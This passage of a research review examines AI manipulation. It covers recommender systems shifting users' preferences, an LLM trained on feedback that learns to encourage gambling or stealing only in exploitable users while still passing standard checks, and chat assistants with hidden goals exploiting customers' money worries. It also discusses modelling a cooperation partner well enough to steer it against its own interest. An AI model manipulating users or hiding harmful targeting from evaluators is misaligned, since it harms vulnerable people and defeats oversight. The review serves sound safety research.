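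## Judging whether manipulation depends on a model of the person

A model that leaves the leap-day error out of its report leaves Priya with a false belief and gives her nothing to judge it by. Whether a system must model her mind to manipulate her in this way, and is safe if it doesn't, depends partly on what counts as manipulation.

Manipulation is influence that works through a person's beliefs, desires or emotions while bypassing their judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine and reject. Manipulation avoids that examination, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where it causes, or is likely to cause,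 significant harm. Falsely claiming that an offer ends in ten minutes to sell someone a kettle they needed anyway is manipulation under the first definition, but the Act probably allows it.

Akbulut and colleagues also call manipulation deliberate. The definition above leaves this out because, if manipulation required a plan, a system that doesn't plan could never count as manipulating anyone.

### Two routes to the same message

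A system can plan a change in somebody's mind. Write b for the person's present state of mind and b′ for the state after message m. The planner picks the message with the highest

Σ P(b′ | b, m) × P(click | b′),

where the sum runs over the possible states b′. Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama, in *Imagine, Don’t Narrate*, built a small world model that could supply the first term. It forecasts hidden factors such as trust and resistance 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurately as models that write out possible futures as text, and fast enough to plan between turns of a conversation. They tested it on a benchmark where the true hidden states are known, which is never so with real people.

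A system can also learn from reactions alone. Suppose a shop's app has 1,000 users and can show either a plain price or a false countdown.

| | Users | Shop after midnight | Click on plain price | Click on false countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious about missing out | 200 | 75% | 10% | 40% |
| Calm | 800 | 12.5% | 20% | 5% |

The learner has no data on which users are anxious. Its only input is whether it is past midnight. It tries both messages and keeps four average click rates, one for each message after midnight and one for each at other times. After midnight there are 150 anxious users and 100 calm ones, so the countdown would get 65 clicks (26%) and the plain price 35 (14%). At other times there are 50 anxious users and 700 calm ones, so the plain price would get 145 clicks and the countdown 55. The learner therefore settles on the countdown after midnight and the plain price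 otherwise, which gets 210 clicks. The plain price alone would get 180 and the countdown alone 120.

Three-quarters of the anxious users now get the false countdown, compared with one in eight of the calm ones. Yet nothing in the learner represents anxiety or a person. The same four averages would work if the users were two kinds of seed and the messages were two watering schedules. If an anxious user calms down but still shops at night, the learner keeps sending the countdown, whereas a planner that detected the change would switch to the plain price.

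The two routes can merge. A large network that receives the hour, typing speed and past purchases of millions of users might learn to summarise these signals in one variable because this is efficient, and that variable might amount to a measure of the user's anxiety. The network would then contain a model of the person, even though its designers had not set out to build one.

### Changing what people want

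The users in the shop example keep the same tastes throughout, but a recommender system, which chooses what to show in a feed, can also increase engagement by changing users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and an item as a vector x. Engagement is the dot product uₜ · x, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. In their simulation, users with particular preferences choose more predictably, so a recommender can engage them more easily.

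Carroll and colleagues compared a "myopic" recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The second recommender drove users' preferences into one narrow region. To measure the damage, the researchers evaluated the chosen items under the preferences users started with and under those they would have developed with a feed of random items.

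| Recommender | Engagement under users' current preferences | Under their starting preferences | Under preferences from a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best in the first column, but its choices had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalised version was trained to weight all three columns equally. It produced somewhat less engagement but kept users' preferences much closer to both baselines.

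Preferences can change without manipulation, as when a good music teacher changes pupils' tastes, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will catch some harmless changes. They also chose a simulation in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, so their results show that such shifts can happen but don't measure how often. They didn't examine whether the harmful recommender had formed a model of its users, but their safeguard needs one, because designers otherwise can't know before deployment how a new recommender would shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained this model on records of what users had seen and chosen.

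### Learning whom to mislead

Language models can also take the second route. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. In therapy-style conversations, "gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their gambling, drinking or stealing, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest sound advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

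In that experiment, background notes described the gameable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues then removed this clue and made favourite colour the only difference, with gameable users preferring red and the others blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. Like the hour in the shop example, favourite colour identified the right targets without describing anyone's state of mind. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" had slowed the learning by making the model more careful. If so, representing the users' weakness had given them some protection.

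The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Filtering out bad conversations stopped a booking assistant from lying that a failed booking had gone through, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. No real users took part, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable.

Newer models don't need such training to target people. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, in some cases with a hidden instruction to promote an option that the model wouldn't otherwise recommend. In one case, an airline customer can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The customer's message says either that money is extremely tight or that money is not an issue, and is otherwise the same. Write e for the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the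 promoted option. The targeting effect is

τ = (e with goal − e without goal, money tight) − (e with goal − e without goal, money no issue).

Fourteen of the models promoted the option, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. Among the nine open-weight models, τ was 10.4 percentage points for money and 6.7 for distress. It rose to 15.8 and 11.6 when the instruction offered points for success and told the model to reason about what the customer believes, wants and fears. The points alone might have caused the rise, so it does not show that reasoning about the customer's mind increases targeting.

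A model could also produce these replies by matching phrases. "Money is tight" tends to precede talk of savings, and the usual tactic with such customers was to present the cost as a saving or an investment. A useful control is for the customer to say that money is tight for a neighbour. If the model still tries to persuade the customer by appealing to tight finances, it is reacting to the phrase and not to the customer's situation.

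### How much personal information adds

The largest trials of persuasion suggest that knowing a person in detail matters less for persuading them than many people fear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table gives the extra change in opinion from each factor.

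| Factor | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Choosing among candidate replies with a model trained to predict opinion change (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

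The researchers personalised the models by giving them the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or by training them on these and nine details such as age and party. No method added more than one point. The prompt to use facts worked best but lowered accuracy. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

The "unpersonalised" models in these trials still read everything that participants typed, so the trials measured only what extra information added. They don't show that persuasion works without any model of the person. Averages would also hide a system that behaves well with 98% of people and exploits the rest. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that other studies of tailored messages disagree. A wrong picture of the person can also make a message less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that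 donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), makes the volume of claims look even more important. It found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people hardly noticed the inaccurate ones. Months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Giving someone more claims than they have time to check can bypass their judgement, and the same claims would work on anyone.

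### Editing the model's picture of the user

An inspector who finds no representation of the user therefore can't conclude that a system is safe, since the shop's learner has none and is still unsafe. Finding one doesn't show manipulation, because an honest adviser also needs to know that the customer is short of money. The important question is whether the influence depends on the representation, which an experimenter can test by changing the representation.

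An experimenter can take a model that promotes the voucher and change its internal encoding of the customer from "short of money" to "comfortable", for instance with the user vector of Holmov and colleagues, while leaving the customer's message unchanged. The experimenter then counts again how often the model promotes the voucher and how often it brings up money to persuade the customer.

| After the edit | Likely explanation |
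|---|---|
| The model still promotes the voucher but stops using money as a lever | The targeting depended on the user representation, and the promotion didn't |
| Both continue unchanged | The model uses the wording of the message or some other cue |
| The model promotes the voucher more | The representation was protecting the customer |

Suppose τ falls from 10 points to 2 after this edit, but only to 9 after a random edit of the same size. Then about 7 of the 10 points depend on the encoded lack of money. If τ doesn't fall, the experimenter should check whether later layers have undone the edit by re-encoding the lack of money from the words "money is extremely tight" in the message.

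*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a similar experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Researchers copied activations from a question without any opinion into the same question with the user's opinion added. This cut sycophancy in a Llama model by 36%, and copying in the other direction induced it. But the experiment removes the effect of an opinion, which might have swayed the model just as much if it had come from a leaflet instead of the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established whether the effect depends on words shared by the opinion and the answer.

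The edit can leave in place a cue that nobody thought to look for. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, erasing "gullible" would have had no effect once the model had learned to go by users' favourite colour. Woodward's toy swap suggests a way to detect such a cue. After training, researchers could swap the favourite colours, giving gullible users blue and independent users red. If the harmful advice then goes to the independent users, the model was following the colour.

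The experimenter should also measure what people do, not only what the model writes. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it changed beliefs or behaviour. Asking people whether they felt manipulated is not enough either. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of a worse choice five- to eightfold, while participants still rated them as helpful.

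### Teaching and care

Stopping models from representing their users' weaknesses, as a precaution against manipulation, would also stop them from giving some kinds of help. A teacher can't help a pupil who thinks an eighth is bigger than a quarter without working out that the pupil is comparing 8 with 4. The teacher uses that knowledge to give the pupil a reason to think again, which engages the pupil's judgement instead of bypassing it. A doctor likewise needs to notice when a patient is too frightened to take in a diagnosis.

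When told to promote an option, GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models Jiang and colleagues tested, was less likely to use money to persuade customers who said they were short of it (τ = −6.7 points). In one reply, it advised such a customer not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell. If this restraint depends on the model representing the customer as short of money, deleting that representation would weaken the restraint. Only OpenAI can test this, because the model's activations aren't public.

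Withholding information can still help where a system has no good use for it. If the shop's learner didn't have the hour as an input, it would show everyone the plain price, since that gets more clicks overall. This works only until the learner finds another feature that correlates with anxiety, such as typing speed. Changing the reward is more dependable. If the shop counted only purchases that customers were still glad they had made a month later, the false countdown would probably lose its advantage after midnight too, and a model that recognised anxious customers could increase its reward by reassuring them.

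## Choosing how to model partners for cooperation

A machine that works alongside someone needs some model of that partner, but the model can be simple or detailed. A designer has four main options:

1. Treat the partner as part of the environment, like the weather.
2. Predict the partner's next actions.
3. Infer the partner's goals and predict its actions from them.
4. Model how the partner learns, and so how it will react over time to what the machine does.

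### Two robots and a sofa

Two robots have to carry a sofa out of a room with two doors. Each heads for a door without knowing the other's choice, and the left door gives the shorter route. The table shows each robot's reward.

| | Partner heads left | Partner heads right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot heads left | 10 | 0 |
| Robot heads right | 0 | 6 |

Suppose the robot trains with a partner that heads left 90% of the time. Heading left earns it 9 on average, and heading right earns 0.6. If it treats the partner as part of the environment, it learns only that the left door is good. Now give it a partner that heads right 90% of the time. Left is worth 1 and right is worth 5.4, but the robot keeps heading left. The world-model theorem in the first section assumed that transition probabilities never change, and a change of partner breaks that assumption. (Multiplayer video models that receive every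 player's key presses avoid the problem, but a robot doesn't get its partner's choice in advance.)

Training the robot equally often with each partner doesn't help much. Going left then earns 5 on average and going right earns 3, so the robot always goes left. A robot that could tell the partners apart would earn 9 with one and 5.4 with the other, or 7.2 on average.

Predicting a partner's actions achieves much of that gain quickly. After the robot sees an unknown partner head right, the odds are nine to one that this partner favours the right door. The chance that the partner heads right again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so going right has an expected value of 4.92 and going left 1.8.

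Modelling a partner's goal helps when the room changes. The partner may favour the right door because its charger is there. If someone moves the charger behind the left door, much as Woodward swapped the toys, a forecast based on the goal switches to the left door, while one based on past moves still predicts the right.

Now suppose that the partner always picks the door that would have earned it the most against the robot's previous choice. Both robots are choosing the right-hand door and earning 6 per trip. A robot that only predicts its partner's next move will keep going right, but one that models how its partner learns can go left once, earn nothing, and then earn 10 on every later trip. Its total is higher from the third trip onward, and after ten trips it has earned 90 instead of 60.

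### Cooking with people

Programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves have beaten experts at Go and StarCraft without playing against people in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that this works because those games are competitive. In one of their examples, a program plans for the worst case and expects to score 3, but scores 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In a matching cooperative example, the program expects its partner to help it reach 8, but the partner makes a mistake and they both score 1.

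They tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitators on separate halves of the data. One imitator served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a person at test time. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with the stand-in. An agent trained with the first imitator did much better with the stand-in.

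Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-trained agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one.

The imitator was a simple model that used 64 features of the kitchen to choose an action, without explicit goals. Carroll and colleagues also built it into the environment, so the agent in training experienced its partner as part of the kitchen's behavior. Even the first option can therefore work if the partner in training resembles the later one. But a planning program that did well with an exact model of its partner got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*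 (2023) later found that such imitators don't cover the full range of human play. The imitators also don't adapt, whereas the people in the study learned to step out of an agent's way.

### Learning to read an unfamiliar agent

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song (2018) trained a network to model each new agent from a few observations of its behaviour. The network produces one description of the agent's lasting character and another of its current state of mind, according to a summary in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026). The network learned to predict the behaviour of several kinds of agent in small grid worlds and passed a false-belief test.

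The network in a 2025 replication, published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, also predicted movements accurately, but the researchers thought it had mainly recognised patterns from its training data, about 10% of which involved false beliefs. The result would be more convincing if the network had been trained without any such scenarios. Some "agents" in the 2018 study moved at random. They had no goals, so they count as inert here, but the same network learned to predict them too. Its success therefore doesn't suggest that networks need separate mechanisms to model agents.

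### A separate predictor for each group

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) did build in separation. A robot in the middle of a room could turn to watch plain spheres, and only their movement indicated what kind of thing each one was. Some stayed still, moved back and forth, or wandered at random. Others visited objects, chased each other, played peekaboo with the robot or copied another sphere's movements.

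The robot's world model had a separate network for each group of spheres whose movements depended on one another, such as a chaser and its target. This design clearly beat a single network that predicted all the spheres together, which Kim and colleagues had tried first and abandoned because it didn't work. They think this is because separate networks aren't affected by accidental correlations between unrelated things.

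That benefit comes from separating things that don't affect each other, not from separating agents from inert things. A stationary sphere had its own network, just as the chaser and its target did. The researchers also supplied the grouping, so the robot didn't have to discover it.

The robot did learn for itself which spheres to watch. Its reward for watching was

error of the old model − error of the new model,

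where the old model is a slowly updated average of earlier versions. A motionless sphere soon offers nothing more to learn, and random movement never becomes predictable. The robot therefore spent most of its attention on the animate spheres, although nobody had given it that category. A robot that sought out large errors instead became fixated on random movement in all eight versions of a test. The successful robot might still have been drawn to anything complicated but learnable, such as a marble rolling through a long maze of chutes.

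### Predicting teammates

*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) combines the first two options. Its world model treats other agents like any other unpredictable part of the environment. A separate teammate predictor estimates what each teammate will do next, and the agent uses those estimates to choose its own action. The table shows results with and without the predictor. The StarCraft figures are percentages of battles won, and the others are average rewards.

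| Task | With teammate predictor | Without |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, three marines a side | 83.0 | 65.0 |
| StarCraft, eight marines a side | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Pistonball, 20 agents moving a ball together | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 | 56.3 |

The fall from 65 to 0 shows only that this system relies on its predictor. QMIX, an older method with neither a world model nor a teammate predictor, won 60% of the same battles after equally long training. The small difference in Pong means little, since scores varied widely across the four training runs. Deihim and colleagues suggest that a Pong player can concentrate on the ball.

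When teammates are still learning, old recordings show behavior they have since dropped, so the system trains its world model mostly on recent experience. Without this preference, its win rate with eight marines fell from 65% to 52%.

### What to infer, and about whom

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's next move is all that matters. In chess, a player also needs to know where the game is heading. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues therefore built a system that learns which kind of forecast to rely on. Four networks produce summaries e₁ to e₄, which help to predict the other agents' actions, what those agents can see, the future state of the game and the system's own future reward. The system combines them as

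z = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + w₄e₄,

and training adjusts the weights to improve its play. (Each feature of a summary has its own weight.)

The best mixture of summaries varied by game. In simplified poker, the summaries of what the opponent could see and of future states mattered most, since the system had to work out a hidden card. The system's forecast of its own reward ranked first in two of the four games. Each summary did poorly in at least one game when used alone, while the mixture matched or beat rival methods in most tests. But a forecast of one's own reward needn't describe anyone's goal, because things without goals, such as a falling rock, also affect reward. A designer who wants a system to understand its partner therefore can't assume that training for reward will produce that understanding.

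*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game to show how a skilled player can fail with an unfamiliar partner. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of the letters A to D. Bob earns 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if he doesn't guess. Suppose Bob has learned that B means 2 and C means 3, but a new Alice uses those two letters the other way round. He will be right half the time and earn nothing on average, the same as if he had never guessed.

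Ni and colleagues' system starts from a collection of trained pairs and groups those that work well with each other's members. For pairs A and B, it measures similarity as

(score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂).

If each pair scores 100 on its own and 40 after the pairs swap partners, their similarity is 0.4. The system trains one specialist for each group. When paired with a new partner, it infers the partner's intentions, such as "pick up an onion", and switches to the specialist for the most similar group.

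In Overcooked, this system matched or beat a single all-purpose agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. Its advantage grew with the number of training partners. Replacing intentions with simple actions such as "move left" lowered the average score only a little, so most of the benefit seems to come from recognising the kind of partner rather than inferring goals. All the test partners were programs, so it is still unclear how well the groups fit people.

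### Anticipating how a partner learns

An ordinary learner improves its play against its partner as the partner is now. Write θ for the learner's settings, φ for its partner's, and V and W for their expected rewards. The ordinary learner changes θ to raise V(θ, φ). A learning-aware method raises

V(θ, φ + η ∂W/∂φ)

instead, where the second term is the partner's settings after its next learning step, and η is the size of that step. What the partner learns depends on what the learner does, so the learner can benefit from changing its partner's behaviour. The robot that heads left once to bring its partner to the better door is doing the same thing.

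The formula assumes that the partner learns in one particular way. If two learning-aware agents each assume that the other is an ordinary learner, both are wrong. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, avoided this problem by training sequence models, networks that read the history of play, with a wide variety of partners. The models learned to work out during a game what kind of partner they had and respond well, without any change to their parameters. They also learned to cooperate without being told how their partners would learn.

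A model that infers its partner's habits from recent play could probably infer that a door has jammed in the same way. Learning in context therefore shows that the model adapts to other agents, but not that it represents them in a special way.

### Written records of mental states

Designers can also give a language model an explicit record of who knows what. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one model convert each story into a step-by-step list of the state of the scene and every character's observations, actions and mental states. Another model then answered questions using both the story and the list.

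The list improved accuracy in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. The largest average gain, 11.1 percentage points, was on conversations that people join and leave partway through. On a reworded set of false-belief stories, lists written by o3-mini raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 from 83.5% to 94.3%. Because o3-mini answered the questions less accurately than o1 did, keeping track of who saw what appears to be a different skill from reasoning about it.

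A plain bullet list worked about as well as a more formal layout, so the benefit comes mainly from the content. But such a list, like the tags in the lookback experiments, might work just as well for security cameras as for minds.

### Whose assignment is it?

A shared record helps cooperation only if each partner can tell who made each entry. Language models increasingly exchange internal data instead of text. One model reads another's key-value cache, the stored numbers that attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier text. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (October 2026) tested whether a model could still tell its own instructions from its partner's after such an exchange.

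Two copies of a model, called Lambda and Theta here, each read a private card with instructions for choosing a delivery service. Lambda had to choose the fastest service and Theta the most reliable. Only Lambda's card included a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then gave Theta access to Lambda's cache and asked which priority Theta had received at the start. The table shows how often Theta answered with Lambda's priority.

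| How Lambda's information reached Theta | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Cache laid over Theta's own, at the same positions | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| The same, with Lambda's cache counting double | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Cache placed in front of Theta's own | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |
| Signed text message | 0% | 0% |

The information about the surcharge always reached Theta when the caches were linked. Each priority belonged to Theta as often as to Lambda, so a model that ignored ownership would be wrong about half the time. Both models were wrong about that often when the caches were overlaid. Lambda's card named Lambda as its owner, but that made little difference.

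When Xu asked Theta for Lambda's priority, Theta answered correctly less often after the move (12.8%) than before (17.3%), so the 5% does not show a solution for Qwen. Theta usually named the priority of Robin, a bystander mentioned on both cards. Moving the cache had made Lambda's priority less influential but had not linked it to Lambda. Theta answered both questions correctly in only about 11% of episodes. Theta's own reports did not help either. With the partner's cache counted double, Qwen's Theta reported an inserted memory in 96.1% of answers, but it also did so in 93.9% when the inserted memory was a copy of its own.

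Xu also gave the two cards different surcharges. In Qwen, moving the cache cut wrong claims about the assignment from 53.8% to 7.5%, but it cut use of Lambda's surcharge only from 50.4% to 42.2%. This might suggest that Qwen treats its own assignment differently from an ordinary fact, but Llama showed no such difference. Theta also had some reason to believe Lambda's card, because a surcharge applies to everyone.

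In an ordinary chat, models can use position and formatting to separate their own words from other people's. These results suggest that models can fail to make this distinction when a new channel removes those cues, even if the text still names its owner. The results come from two small models and one family of artificial tasks, so larger models may do better. For now, a system that shares caches should track each cache's owner outside the model.

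### Does scale make built-in separation unnecessary?

Many researchers would expect a large enough network to learn whatever partner model it needs. Weis and colleagues' results support this view. So does the chaser in an earlier section, which had no built-in partner model but came to depend on activity it shared with its target. Kim and colleagues' single network failed, but it was a small one from 2020. Carroll and colleagues themselves thought training in many more kitchens might recover most of what their self-trained agents lost.

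But a larger network doesn't give an agent a reason to model its partners. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) relied on Overcooked kitchens in which the best way to play depends on the partner's characteristics. A robot that has only ever had one partner gains nothing from telling partners apart, however large its network is. Larger models also still needed Zhou and colleagues' lists, which added 13–14 points for two larger Qwen3 models and 1–2 for two small ones, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

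Scale will probably make separate networks for separate agents unnecessary. Varied partners in training will still matter, and so will explicit records of ownership wherever one model reads another's internal data. People can also read and correct explicit records.

### The same model in a competitor's hands

An agent that can model a partner well can also model an opponent well. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues designed their model mainly for games against opponents. Zhou and colleagues had a model predict the other party's reaction before acting, and its scores rose more in competitive conversations than in cooperative ones.

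Knowing how a partner learns is especially easy to misuse. Suppose the left door now earns the robot 10 and its partner only 1, while the right door still earns each of them 6. The partner learns as before, so the robot can head left once and the partner will follow, because 1 is better than nothing. The robot's earnings rise from 6 to 10 a trip, and its partner's fall from 6 to 1. If the designer rewarded the robot for the pair's total earnings, the robot would use the same knowledge but keep choosing the right door, which earns them 12 a trip instead of 11.
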